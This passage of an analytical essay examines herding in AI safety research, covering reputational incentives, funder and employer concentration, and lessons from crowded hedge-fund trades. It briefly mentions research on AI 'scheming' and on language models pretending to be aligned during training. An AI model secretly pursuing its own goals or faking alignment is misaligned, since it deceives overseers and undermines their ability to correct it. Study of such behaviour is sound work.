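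Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that this result usually does not require skilled managers to make the same mistakes. Their paper was a comment on Scharfstein and Stein, who had thought that it did. If skilled managers' mistakes are independent, the second manager's reputation depends only on whether she is right. In the example, the chance that she is skilled is 62 per cent if she is right and 29 per cent if she is wrong. She has no reason to copy if success and failure are equally likely at the outset. But if the investment starts with a 60 per cent chance of success and the first manager invests, a second manager with an unfavourable judgement still thinks success is 60 per cent likely. Investing gives her an expected reputation of 48 per cent, compared with 42 per cent for staying out. So a person who wants to look competent has a reason to choose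 whatever already seems more likely to be right.

An AI safety researcher faces a similar choice if she privately expects transformative AI in 2045 and her colleagues expect it in 2030. If she prepares for 2030 and nothing happens, she can point out that the best-informed people made the same mistake, whereas she would be wrong alone if she prepared for 2045 and AI arrived in 2030. Her incentive to follow her colleagues may be even stronger than in the model, where employers eventually see the result, because nobody can check a forecast for 2045 for many years. Until then, funders and employers may judge forecasters partly by whether respected people agree with them.

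Direct evidence that this affects AI safety is thin. AE Studio found that alignment researchers overestimated how many of their colleagues expected AGI within five years. People with longer timelines may be keeping them to themselves, or people with short timelines may just talk about them more. Concern for reputation can also discourage people from copying others, or at least from admitting it. An organiser of the 2022 survey suggested that some respondents may have answered because it is "cool" to have a view of one's own.

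People's concern for their standing in a group can also affect whom they ignore. A commenter on the essay about deference worried that members of the field might take a forecast from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of deep learning, as a reason to believe the opposite. They could treat whole disciplines relevant to AI, such as cognitive science and the history of technology, the same way.

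### Shared offices and reading lists

People who work together are exposed to all of these influences at once, because they hear the same arguments, see the same choices and depend on the same people's good opinion. Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes funders and researchers who live and work in the same few buildings in a handful of cities, and who are often friends or partners. It warns that they may mistake groupthink for truth. It also acknowledges that close ties help people share information quickly and were almost unavoidable in such a small field.

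Such ties can make evidence look more independent than it is. Transformer quotes a group of researchers who compared studies of "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, with flawed research on ape language from about 50 years ago. They noted that a small, overlapping set of authors who know one another well had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming. The overlap doesn't make the findings false, and the critics themselves take the risk seriously.

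Reading lists can have a similar effect before people enter the field. One critic complained that people in AI safety would hardly talk to anyone who had not absorbed the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and some of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and feared this would lead everyone to make correlated mistakes. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI disagreed that the field was so uniform. He had started on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence*, and he already knew of the institute's approach but didn't like it. Another commenter thought most active researchers accepted only parts of what Bostrom and Yudkowsky had written. The memos that attendees read before answering the Summit survey raise the same concern about a more recent reading list.

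### Finding the same answer independently

Researchers may also converge because they are right. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has said that he, Scott Garrabrant and Paul Christiano came from very different directions and ended up working on essentially the same problem of what abstraction is and where human concepts come from. He thinks that people have to work through several layers of a problem before they can see its main bottlenecks, and that researchers' views grow more alike the longer they stay in the field. One reader concluded that researchers who have converged this way should stick with similar approaches rather than diversify for its own sake.

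If three researchers each have a 70 per cent chance of judging a problem correctly, and all three independently think it is the main bottleneck, the chance that they are right is 93 per cent, assuming even odds beforehand. If two of them copied the first, the chance is only 70 per cent. Wentworth's example probably lies in between, because the three men belong to a small community whose members read one another's work. People who reject a field's main ideas are also more likely to leave it, so those who remain would seem to have converged even if nobody had changed their mind.

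Economists also find it hard to tell whether investors are copying each other or separately making the same choice. Bikhchandani and Sharma say that an investor herds if seeing others' decisions makes her reverse her own. They contrast this with "spurious herding", in which people facing similar problems with similar information make similar choices. For example, many investors may sell shares when interest rates rise without copying anyone. Similarly, many researchers may shorten their timelines after a surprisingly capable model appears. Bikhchandani and Sharma recommend removing the effect of public news and then looking for any remaining similarity. Even that would not reveal people's motives, and Bikhchandani and Sharma doubt that data on trades alone can separate the causes.

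Asking people what they believe can provide more information than watching what they do. Çelen and Kariv (2004), in *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, used an experiment that recorded participants' beliefs as well as their choices, and so could tell whether they were ignoring their own evidence or merely acting alike. A similar study of AI safety could ask newcomers for their views before they enter a training programme or join a shared office, then ask again afterwards, both openly and anonymously. The explanations lead to different predictions:

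| Why people agree | Views before hearing colleagues | Anonymous views afterwards | Likely effect of publishing an accurate headcount |
|---|---|---|---|
| They share an argument but have no count | Agree if they already know the argument, and give the same reasons | Agree | Some move to less crowded work |
| They are in an information cascade | Differ | Agree | The crowd may attract more people |
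| They are protecting their reputations | Differ | Differ more than their public views | The crowd looks safer to join |
| They found the answer independently | Agree, but reach the answer in different ways | Agree | Some move to less crowded work |

The patterns would be less clear in practice, since one person may have several motives. Dates would also help distinguish independent discovery from imitation. Independent discovery would be the better explanation if researchers in separate places took up a problem before any prominent person endorsed it, while imitation would be more likely if most of them switched soon after the endorsement and cited nothing else.

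Mechanistic interpretability could provide a test of whether imitation draws research groups into a field. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in it "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Its supporters could reply that many people independently judged the problem important. According to Transformer, Google DeepMind has pulled back from some of its work in the area. If other groups leave before studying DeepMind's reasons or getting disappointing results of their own, that will suggest that imitation also helped bring them in.

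## How funders and employers narrow the choice

Researchers who never copy one another can still end up studying the same scenario if the same organisation pays them. Coefficient Giving is the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety. In 2025 it made more than 200 grants for technical safety research, worth $157 million, and late that year its technical team had three grant investigators. If those three share a belief about how AI will develop, it can influence what hundreds of people work on.

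### Who pays for AI safety

Most of Coefficient's money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), updated on 1 November, compares what the main philanthropic funders gave to AI safety in 2025 with what they expect to give in 2026.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m |
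| OpenAI Foundation (a non-profit with a large stake in OpenAI) | $0 | $250m |
| Longview Philanthropy (an adviser to large donors) | $60m | $200m |
| Macroscopic (a Swiss non-profit interested in AI misuse and AI welfare) | $30m | $100m |
| Astralis Foundation (a pooled fund, mainly for work in Asia and Europe) | no figure | $100m |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (mostly grants against existential risk from AI) | $35m | $64m |
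| Lightcone Commons (joint grant rounds for several donors) | $0 | $45m |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (quick grants for urgent gaps) | $15m | $40m |
| Five smaller funders | $17m | $53m |

Coefficient's share of these totals falls from about 72 per cent in 2025 to 54 per cent in 2026. Much of the fall comes from counting $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which by November had not published a list of its grants in this area. Without that money, Coefficient's share in 2026 would be 62 per cent. Many of the figures are best guesses, and some money appears twice because funders give to one another. The totals also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety staff.

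A funder's share of the money can differ from its share of the decisions. Moskovitz is paying for $29 million of the $63 million in grants from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round in 2026, but the fund's own evaluators recommended those grants. Coefficient advises dozens of other donors, whose giving may reflect its judgement. Counting donors can therefore overstate how many independent opinions informed the grants.

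### Coefficient's own case for more funders

Coefficient would like its share to be smaller. In Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), its staff gave four reasons:

- Good Ventures declines some excellent opportunities. Some conservative groups that could do useful work on AI policy are a poor fit for it, for example.
- Policy groups have more influence if their funders suit their audience. A group working on European policy benefits from European donors, and many organisations want only a minority of their money to come from one source.
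- Other funders can correct Coefficient's blind spots and make different bets.
- The whole field is short of money. Philanthropists gave roughly 20 times as much to limit climate change.

The staff estimated that they can typically offer outside donors grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety. They gave no calculation and were appealing for donors. Part of the advantage may also be unrelated to variety. If an organisation limits Good Ventures to half its budget, each dollar from another donor allows Good Ventures to give another dollar, which adds money without adding much independent judgement.

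Coefficient is a good example of the third reason. It was slow to see that better AI models were making technical safety research more productive, and its staff were glad that the Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been paying for some of that research.

Relying on one funder is most dangerous when that funder changes its mind. By one estimate from early 2025, many AI safety organisations received about 80 per cent of their budgets from Good Ventures. According to the same account, Good Ventures had recently stopped supporting a range of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks, research on whether AI systems could be sentient, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each decision may have been right, but an organisation that could lose 80 per cent of its budget has a strong reason to keep its plans close to its funder's.

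### From a funder's forecast to a field's output

A funder's view of the future can pass through several stages before it appears in published research. The first, the funder's choice of research areas, is well documented. In early 2025, Coefficient Giving invited applications for technical safety research and expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Its *Request for Proposals* described two scenarios that "shape our choice of research areas". In one, agents built from language models can do most of the work of today's knowledge workers within a few years, and some develop goals that conflict with those of their developers. In the other, AI advances far beyond human ability and many of today's safety techniques stop working.

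The staff listed 21 research areas and marked eight as favourites. All eight involve studying or testing current kinds of neural networks, for example by checking whether a language model pretends to be aligned during training. The staff set a high bar for three other areas: more transparent designs for language models, conceptual work on the risks of powerful AI, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. A new idea for the second scenario therefore faced a higher bar than a new way to make a chatbot misbehave. The staff acknowledged that the list favoured areas their evaluators knew and was not meant to rank research by importance.

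Applicants then have to fit their work to the call. Coefficient said it might ask them to connect their proposals to the two scenarios. It encouraged anyone choosing between areas to avoid the three it discouraged and ideally pick one of its favourites. This gave applicants a clear incentive to adapt, but it is unclear how many changed their research and how many changed only the wording. Coefficient also expected to fund some projects outside its list.

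Training programmes then supply people for the funded work. In 2019 Coefficient gave its first grant to the programme that became MATS, which was then a side project run by students. According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), MATS now trains cohorts of around 100 people several times a year, and more than 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety. Coefficient has also supported BlueDot Impact, whose courses have trained more than 4,500 people, and in September 2026 BlueDot took over Coefficient's grants for people changing careers. The same funder often pays for a researcher's training and later for her job. Mentors, rather than the funder, may choose what trainees study, although many mentors presumably depend on the same funding.

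A made-up example shows how much these stages could narrow a field. Suppose 200 applicants are evenly divided between two topics, and a funder accepts 60 per cent of proposals on the first topic and 20 per cent on the second. Three-quarters of its 80 grants then go to the first topic. If half the people who prefer the second topic rewrite their proposals to fit the first, the funder makes 90 grants on the first topic and 10 on the second. If next year's 200 applicants train with these grantees and their interests divide in the same 90 to 10 ratio, about 96 per cent of the next grants will go to the first topic, even if nobody rewrites a proposal.

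The original researchers were evenly divided over which topic was most important, so the number of projects on this one mostly reflects the funder's opinion. An outsider who saw more than a hundred projects might conclude that more than a hundred researchers had judged the topic the most important. The findings could still be sound, since choosing a topic does not determine the results.

Something like this may happen when other institutions take up a funded idea. Coefficient supported Redwood Research's early work on AI control, and the UK government's AI Security Institute now does similar work, which Coefficient counts among its successes. The institute may have judged the research on its merits, in which case its interest is evidence that the idea is good. But an observer would need to know how Redwood, the institute and Coefficient each came to the idea before counting them as three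 separate supporters.

Researchers also influence funders. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, wrote in the annual letter that better models had made safety experiments more tractable by early 2025, and that the main shortages were now money and people. His staff responded late to this change in research conditions. Spending on technical safety then rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025.

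### A team for short timelines

Coefficient Giving has also organised some of its work around short timelines. According to its staff profile *Claire Zabel*, Zabel leads a team called Short Timelines Special Projects, which looks for initiatives that would be especially helpful if transformative AI came soon. She previously ran the team that funds training and recruitment. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, from May 2026, Coefficient staff explain that as their timelines shortened, they spent more time recruiting founders for projects they wanted to exist, and closed a call for proposals to free up staff for this. Coefficient's change in forecast therefore removed a source of funding for people with different plans.

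Coefficient is still not betting everything on AI arriving early. Berger describes a "diversified approach" that favours work likely to be useful in many different futures, and writes that Coefficient has no single theory of how to make AI go well. He also admits that people with short timelines have predicted recent progress better than he has. No public figures show how much of the $1 billion will go to projects that pay off only if AI comes soon.

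### Does Anthropic employ most of the talent?

Employers can steer researchers toward the same work more directly than funders can, because they assign the work. In April 2026, a researcher who had helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, under which AI companies promise to halt development if tests reveal dangerous capabilities, described how the field's talent had concentrated at the AI company Anthropic. The researcher wrote that in 2024 Anthropic probably employed more of that talent, weighted by skill, than any other organisation, but less than half. By 2026, the researcher wrote, it clearly employed a majority, and the community no longer had much of an existence outside it.

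The researcher gave no count. McAleese's 2025 list of 614 people in technical safety includes 40 at Anthropic. For those 40 to make up half the talent, each would have to be worth an average of about 14 people elsewhere. The list probably missed many of the company's safety staff. If Anthropic had 200 and the rest of the field were the same size, each would have to be worth about three. That is possible, given how much the best researchers differ from the median, but nobody has measured it.

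One reader called the claim an exaggeration and pointed to the many organisations outside Anthropic. Another thought it was plausible for technical work but false for governance, policy, forecasting and public opinion. McAleese estimated that nearly half the field does non-technical work, so Anthropic could have most of the technical talent and still have less than half of the field's talent overall.

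A third reader explained why technical researchers might find it hard to be independent, even if there are plenty of them. Many of the most worrying behaviours do not appear in small models, so people without access to the largest ones are at a disadvantage. AI companies also publish some findings late or never, so an outsider may spend months on a discovery that a company has already made. Both problems give researchers a reason to join a leading company or choose topics that its staff will help with.

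Anthropic has 13 safety-related teams, so researchers who work there can study different topics, but most people who join are betting that a leading developer will use their research. The claim allowed that this could be the right bet. If the best plan is to help a careful company stay far enough ahead that it can use safer methods, much of the talent has to go there. The bet is a bad one if Anthropic is wrong about important questions, reasons in ways that suit its profits or status, or cannot make good use of more people.

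Pay also draws people to safety jobs at AI companies. Berger writes that some of the people Coefficient tries to hire think these jobs would do about as much good as grantmaking, and the jobs can pay millions of dollars a year. Someone who considers the two options equally useful may choose the one that pays more.

### The money from Anthropic's shareholders

All seven of Anthropic's co-founders have pledged, without legal obligation, to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* estimated the pledges at $37.8 billion, using the company's February 2026 valuation of $380 billion. Other employees also plan to give, and Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, according to Chen's *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026).

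Funding for AI safety could soon grow substantially. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports an estimate that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. Berger told him that spending a tenth of this each year would come to about $40 billion. If 5 per cent of that went to AI safety, the field would receive $2 billion a year, more than all the funders in the table together expect to give in 2026.

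Whether the extra $2 billion widens the field depends on who directs it. Coefficient's share would fall from 54 to 26 per cent if none of the money went through it, and rise to 78 per cent if all of it did. Smith describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for the money. Berger replied that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and that he has no idea how much it will receive, because the donors are separate individuals.

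The founder of a new advisory service for donors argues that individual donors could make funding more varied. They can pay for lobbying and politically contentious projects that a private foundation cannot easily fund, and donors with different main worries, such as concentration of power or misuse, would build different portfolios. The founder has a stake in donors seeking advice, but also warned that only 30 to 60 people in the world seriously evaluate AI safety grants. If thousands of new donors consult those same people, they could end up with similar portfolios.

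A critic replied that money from Anthropic's donors would narrow the field. He expected them to assume that alignment is solvable, that building more capable AI helps to solve it, and that technical research does more good than campaigning. He predicted that researchers would move into technical work to get funding, and that people who want to stop AI development would lose out. The founder agreed that most of the money would probably go to technical research. Neither had data on the donors' plans, but there are signs that the donors share a background. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco, more than twice as many as from four of its main rivals combined.

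Political work could become crowded even if donors want variety. In *The Flood*, Leicht argues that Washington has only a handful of AI safety advocacy organisations and that one narrow school of tactical thinking dominates them. New donors would have to give these groups more money than they can use or hold back. He wants people to build a wider range of organisations before the money arrives.

The donors' wealth is also tied to AI's success. Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the next wave of funding depends on the success of the companies whose risks it is meant to reduce. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Jaan Tallinn, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's original donor, are heavily exposed to AI as well. If AI progress stalls, timelines will lengthen, but money to use the extra time will run short. One person Chen consulted thought this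 might not matter much, because funding would be worth less in that case.

Large AI holdings also raise doubts about a funder's independence. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India's *Change agents* reports that he and his wife moved the stake, worth an estimated $500 million, into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. In October 2026 Coefficient announced that it and Good Ventures would by default donate any shares from their investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. This policy removes a financial motive but cannot make the funders' forecasts more independent.

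### The OpenAI Foundation and governments

The OpenAI Foundation could become the largest alternative to Coefficient. Its stake in OpenAI was worth about $220 billion by one estimate from spring 2026. Its "AI resilience" programme covers defences against biological and cyber attacks, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. This mix gives less weight to AI takeover than Coefficient's technical call did, and could bring money to neglected scenarios. But an OpenAI co-founder runs the programme, and Manifund could name only three people working on it. Outsiders cannot apply to the foundation for AI safety grants, and Berger told Smith that the foundation's areas of interest overlap considerably with Coefficient's.

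Governments are another source of money, but a modest one so far. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Its backers include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and the Tactical Opportunities Fund, so even this public programme relies partly on AI companies and existing safety donors. Berger notes that government institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

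### Why one expert funder might do better

A funder who reads hundreds of applications can see where researchers are crowding, and so can act as the planner the field otherwise lacks. In the example with 380 people on the early scenario and 20 on the late one, a funder could put the next 107 researchers it pays for on the late scenario, which would bring the ratio to the ideal three to one without anyone having to change jobs.

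Berger says Coefficient tries to equalise marginal returns across its funds. Its staff also argue that they know things applicants do not, because they have watched the results of hundreds of grants since 2015 and grantees tell them things in private.

They use this knowledge to look for work that nobody has proposed. In *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, Coefficient Giving staff write that most activities that would improve the outcome of transformative AI have no significant project behind them, mainly because funders receive few promising applications for them. Their examples include policy work in neglected countries and software to protect AI companies from theft. Coefficient's *Project Tailwind*, launched in September 2026, invites founders to take on such problems, with grants from $200,000 to more than $200 million. Scattered small donors would struggle to start organisations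 on that scale.

The same power makes a mistaken forecast more harmful. A funder who wrongly believes the early scenario is 19 times as important as the late one will consider a 380/20 split ideal and keep hiring in that ratio. Berger warns of a related problem, in which a funder thinks it has all the answers and treats grantees almost like subcontractors. He thinks funding any project that is cost-effective enough, whatever its strategy, helps to avoid this. Project Tailwind is more prescriptive, because Coefficient supplies a list of the initiatives it wants.

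People also disagree about how much expertise a grantmaker needs. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, asked why Coefficient was so short of staff when that fund's part-time evaluators can distribute millions of dollars after a month or two of work. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million. He argued that if quick judgements work, Coefficient could make them too, and if they do harm, the fund should stop making them.

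A Coefficient grantmaker replied that an organisation may do good work and still have a gap in its budget because it is waiting for a different donor, its next project falls below Coefficient's standard, or Coefficient's staff have not had time to look at it. He sometimes knew something unfavourable about a grantee and wondered whether the fund's evaluators would have decided differently with more time. One of those evaluators, thezvi (2025), writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he spent far more than the required hours and still had to rely heavily on rules of thumb.

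The reply supports the case for expertise, but private information is hard for others to check. Another reader suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which of these explanations applied to each applicant. That would help the fund avoid poor grants, but if its evaluators deferred to Coefficient's verdicts, the field would lose one of its few independent opinions.

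## What crowded trades in finance show

Professional investors also act on the same arguments as their rivals, often without knowing how many rivals have already done so. Economists can study the results in detail because markets record prices every day. A crowded trade is an investment position held by so many investors that its returns shrink and it becomes dangerous for them all to exit at once.

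A crowded trade usually builds up in stages. An investor finds that trading on a pattern in share prices earns more than the risk seems to justify. Others find the pattern or hear about it, and their purchases shrink the price difference that made it profitable. Investors then borrow, so that a smaller profit on each dollar of shares still gives a good return on their own money. Borrowing also multiplies losses, so if one large holder has to sell quickly, the change in prices can force others to sell too.

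### Shrinking returns and growing debts

Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, followed these stages by simulating a simple strategy on thousands of US shares from 1995 to August 2007. Each day the strategy buys shares that did worse than average the day before and bets against shares that did better, so it makes money when those price moves reverse. It earned an average of 1.38 per cent a day before trading costs in 1995, but the average fell to 0.44 per cent by 2000 and 0.13 per cent in 2007. The decline is informative even though nobody could have earned the 1995 return in practice, which would have meant trading almost 4,800 different shares every day.

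Meanwhile, investors were putting much more money into hedge funds, which are private funds that can borrow and bet on falling prices. Among funds that bought some shares and bet against others, average assets grew from $62 million in January 1994 to $229 million in July 2007. Khandani and Lo thought competition from this money helped reduce the strategy's returns, along with better trading technology and calmer markets.

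They also calculated how many dollars of positions a fund would have needed, per dollar of its own money, to keep earning what the strategy earned in 1998. These positions include both the shares the fund bought and those it bet against.

| Year | Average daily return without extra borrowing | Positions needed per dollar of the fund's own money |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 0.57% | $2.00 |
| 2000 | 0.44% | $2.56 |
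| 2002 | 0.45% | $2.52 |
| 2004 | 0.37% | $3.04 |
| 2006 | 0.15% | $7.76 |
| 2007 | 0.13% | $8.96 |

Investors call this kind of borrowing leverage, which is unrelated to the sense of the word in "high-leverage scenario". The table shows how much funds would have needed to borrow. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' own records of their actual borrowing.

### Returns after publication

A good investment idea can lose value because someone publishes it. In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, McLean and Pontiff (2016) examined 97 predictors from 80 academic studies. A predictor is a public fact about a company or its shares, such as its size or recent returns, that helps forecast which shares will do well. For most predictors, McLean and Pontiff simulated buying the fifth of shares with the best forecasts and betting against the fifth with the worst.

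| Period | Average monthly return |
|---|---|
| Years covered by the original study | 0.582% |
| After those years but before publication | 0.402% |
| After publication | 0.264% |

McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor's returns with its own earlier average and found that they were 26 per cent lower before publication and 58 per cent lower after it.

The timing of the fall helps to show its cause. If the original studies had found only chance patterns, the returns should have vanished as soon as the studies' data ended. If the returns compensated investors for risk, publication should have made no difference. But if investors had mispriced the shares and learned of the mistake from the published research, returns should have fallen after publication. Chance and similar biases can explain at most the first 26 points of the fall, because some of that drop may have come from investors who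 read drafts early. McLean and Pontiff therefore attribute at least 32 points to trading by investors who had learned of the research. Trading in the relevant shares also increased after publication.

About 42 per cent of the average return survived after publication, over a period that averaged 13 years. More survived in shares that are costly to trade or carry risks that are hard to hedge, where investors find it harder to correct a price.

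After publication, a predictor's returns also became more closely correlated with those of other published predictors and less with those of unpublished ones. McLean and Pontiff suggest that the same investors were now trading on all the published predictors. Strategies based on quite different ideas can therefore fail together because the same investors use them.

### Crowds that investors cannot count

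Falling returns should eventually discourage new investors, but some strategies show few signs of being crowded. Jeremy Stein (2009), in *Presidential Address*, calls these strategies "unanchored". An investor using one cannot know how many others are entering the trade at the same time.

Suppose a share is worth $100 but trades at $90, and each fund that buys it raises the price by $1. Funds that estimate what the share is worth will stop buying at $100, after ten of them have bought. They do not need to know how many others have bought, because they can compare the price with their estimate.

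Suppose good news has raised a share's price from $90 to $95, and funds buy the share because its price is rising. If five funds buy, the price will reach the share's proper value of $100, but if fifteen buy, it will reach $110. Each purchase makes the rise look stronger, and the funds cannot tell from the price how much of the rise came from the news and how much from one another's buying.

Investors following a momentum strategy buy shares that have risen over recent months and bet against those that have fallen. *Comomentum* (Lou and Polk, 2022) estimates how many investors are doing this by measuring how closely the prices of momentum shares move together, after removing the effects of industry, company size and other common influences. Investors who buy or sell the same group of shares at the same time push the prices of those shares in the same direction, so closer movement suggests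 a larger crowd.

Momentum strategies returned 12.7 per cent less in the first year, and another 13 per cent less in the second, in the most crowded fifth of the period than in the least crowded fifth. The pattern fits prices that had overshot and then fallen back. Returns were also more volatile and more prone to large losses when the trade was crowded.

Lou and Polk checked whether crowding was the cause. Their measure did not predict momentum returns between 1927 and 1964, when professional institutions owned few shares. After 1980, it predicted reversals much better for shares that institutions owned heavily. When they calculated the measure for the same shares a year too early, it added no useful information. They acknowledge that some unknown risk might still explain the results.

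For strategies that buy cheap shares, a similar measure showed the opposite pattern, with more activity followed by higher returns. Buying a cheap share makes it less cheap, so these investors can tell when to stop and do not push the price too far.

Lou and Polk's work gives two further reasons why crowding is hard to fix. In the short run, a growing crowd can make a momentum strategy more profitable, because newcomers push prices further in the direction that earlier investors bet on. In their theoretical model, momentum trading destabilised prices even when everyone knew exactly how much money was following the strategy, because investors did not cut back enough to offset the extra money.

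### August 2007

In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used computer models to choose shares suffered their largest losses to date. Press reports put the month's losses at 5 to 30 per cent for some of the most consistently profitable funds. The chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs described "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". In practice, such losses should never happen if a risk model is right, so the models probably did not account for a danger absent from their historical data.

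Most of the worst-hit funds balanced the shares they bought with bets against other shares, so that moves in the overall market would hardly affect them. They lost heavily on Tuesday and Wednesday, although the US market rose on both days.

Khandani and Lo simulated their simple strategy over the week. A fund with $8 of positions for each dollar of its own money would have lost 4.6 per cent on Tuesday, 11.3 per cent on Wednesday and 11.4 per cent on Thursday, then gained 23.7 per cent on Friday. The daily returns add up to a loss of less than 2 per cent for a fund that kept its positions all week, and about 14 per cent for one that halved them before Friday.

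Khandani and Lo think that a large firm with losses in the troubled American mortgage market needed cash or wanted to reduce its risk, so it quickly sold a portfolio of shares, which were easy to sell. Its sales lowered the prices of those shares, and buying back the shares it had bet against raised their prices. Any fund with similar positions lost money, and many cut their own positions, which caused further losses on Thursday.

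Each fund held hundreds of different positions and looked well diversified, but many had searched the same historical data for patterns and used the same commercial software to control risk. Khandani and Lo attribute the size of the losses partly to a general lack of awareness of crowding.

Friday's rebound supports their explanation, because prices would probably have stayed down if the strategies had permanently stopped working. The comparison with August 1998 also points to crowding. The same simple strategy showed no sign of stress that month, even though a crisis in bond markets nearly destroyed the fund Long-Term Capital Management. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer firms then traded both bonds and shares in this way, less money followed such strategies, and funds borrowed less.

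Khandani and Lo's evidence is indirect, and they called their hypotheses tentative. In a later paper with the same title, *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2011), they used records of individual transactions and dated the start of the episode earlier. They found signs of one burst of selling on 1 August and a longer one on the morning of 6 August. They also concluded that firms that normally trade against a rush of buying or selling temporarily withdrew their money from 8 August, which left fewer buyers when others needed to sell. Some selling had begun in July, and they found evidence that it continued until the end of the year.

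### What carries over to AI safety research

None of these economists was writing about research or philanthropy. The comparison that follows is not theirs, and it holds only in some respects.

One more researcher adds less to a crowded scenario, just as another dollar earns less in a popular trade. A published argument for entering can also lose value as people act on it. The first essay to point out that a scenario is neglected may stop being correct once enough readers have started working on that scenario. Nobody has measured how quickly such arguments lose value in AI safety, and the 58 per cent fall in share returns can't be used to estimate the rate.

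Of the four reasons that Delaney gives for preparing for short timelines, only the first, that few people will have had the chance to work on AI safety, becomes less true as more people join. For example, people can foresee the near future better than the distant one however many of them prepare for it. The first reason is like a pricing mistake, which investors can remove by trading on it, while the other three are like a payment for bearing risk, which should persist after publication. Diminishing returns still apply to all four.

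Part of the fall in returns that McLean and Pontiff found came before publication, probably because some of the original studies had overestimated returns. Similarly, people who compare many rough estimates of leverage and choose the highest are likely to choose one that is too high, even if nobody else has acted on it.

Stein's point about invisible crowds also applies to researchers, as the example of the year-old headcount showed. People who read an essay that correctly calls for more work on the late scenario cannot tell how many other readers it has persuaded, so too many of them may switch to that scenario.

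A researcher can find an anchor by judging particular projects. If she looks for a valuable experiment to run and finds that other teams have taken all the good ones, she learns that the area is crowded without having to count the people in it. Someone who enters an area because it is growing is more like a momentum investor. A growing area can offer more jobs, conferences and citations every year while each newcomer adds less to safety, much as a crowded trade can do well before it reverses.

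Lou and Polk's method suggests a way to look for crowding when people's plans are unknown. One could check which research agendas gain and lose staff together, after allowing for public news such as the release of a surprising model. Agendas that look unrelated may depend on the same funder or the same assumption, such as the continued use of language models. Hiring data are much sparser than price data, so the method would give only a rough indication.

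### Where research differs from a market

Investors compete for the same profits. Suppose a pricing mistake is worth $100 million a year and ten funds share it equally, so each earns $10 million. If an eleventh joins, it gains about $9.1 million but adds nothing to the total, because all of its profit comes from the other ten.

Unlike investors in a crowded trade, researchers who share an aim can add to one another's work. With logarithmic returns, an eleventh researcher adds only about a seventh as much progress as the second did, but takes nothing away from the first ten. A crowded research area's total output therefore keeps growing as people join, although some of them could have done more good elsewhere. Researchers who care about the shared result have a reason to leave an area before it gets as crowded as a trade would. That reason is weaker for people who choose work for its pay or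 standing, because their incentives are closer to an investor's.

Sharing an aim also makes it easier for safety researchers to be open than for hedge funds, which help their rivals when they reveal their positions. A researcher who publishes her plans usually helps her colleagues, so people in the field could reduce invisible crowding by telling one another what they are working on. Some secrecy would remain, because AI companies withhold certain findings and applicants compete for grants.

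But in the model where investors know the size of the crowd, they still overshoot. A count of researchers would therefore help only if people responded to it strongly and quickly enough.

Research also has no market prices. A fund manager can see every day whether a strategy is making money, but a researcher working on an overcrowded scenario may have to wait decades to learn which scenario actually happens. Salaries and grants are poor substitutes for prices because they show what employers and funders will pay for, which may differ from what reduces the danger. An investor who spots a pricing error can profit by correcting it, but a researcher gets no automatic reward for moving to a neglected scenario. Crowding in research could therefore last longer than crowding in shares.

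The lack of market prices in safety research also gives some protection against one exit causing others. When one fund sells, the shares that other funds hold immediately lose value, which can force those funds to sell too. A researcher who leaves a crowded scenario doesn't reduce the value of her colleagues' past results, and she makes the next contribution slightly more valuable. Her exit normally makes staying more attractive, unless the remaining team is too small to function.

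Research has no direct equivalent of borrowed money either. A researcher can't borrow eight years of work for each year of her own, then lose it all because of one bad week. The nearest parallel is an organisation that has committed to salaries and office rent because it expects grants it hasn't yet received.

### When a large funder withdraws

A large funder may withdraw suddenly for reasons unrelated to the work itself, just as shares fell in August 2007 because somebody had lost money on mortgages. The collapse of FTX in 2022 showed that safety grants can disappear because a donor has lost money on cryptocurrency.

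Organisations with the same main funder can all lose income at once, even if their research has nothing in common. Suppose that funder withdraws when each organisation has savings equal to six months of costs. An organisation that received 80 per cent of its budget from the funder can cover the shortfall for about seven and a half months, and one that received 30 per cent can cover it for 20 months. The first may have to dismiss staff before another funder can assess it, while the second has time to find new support.

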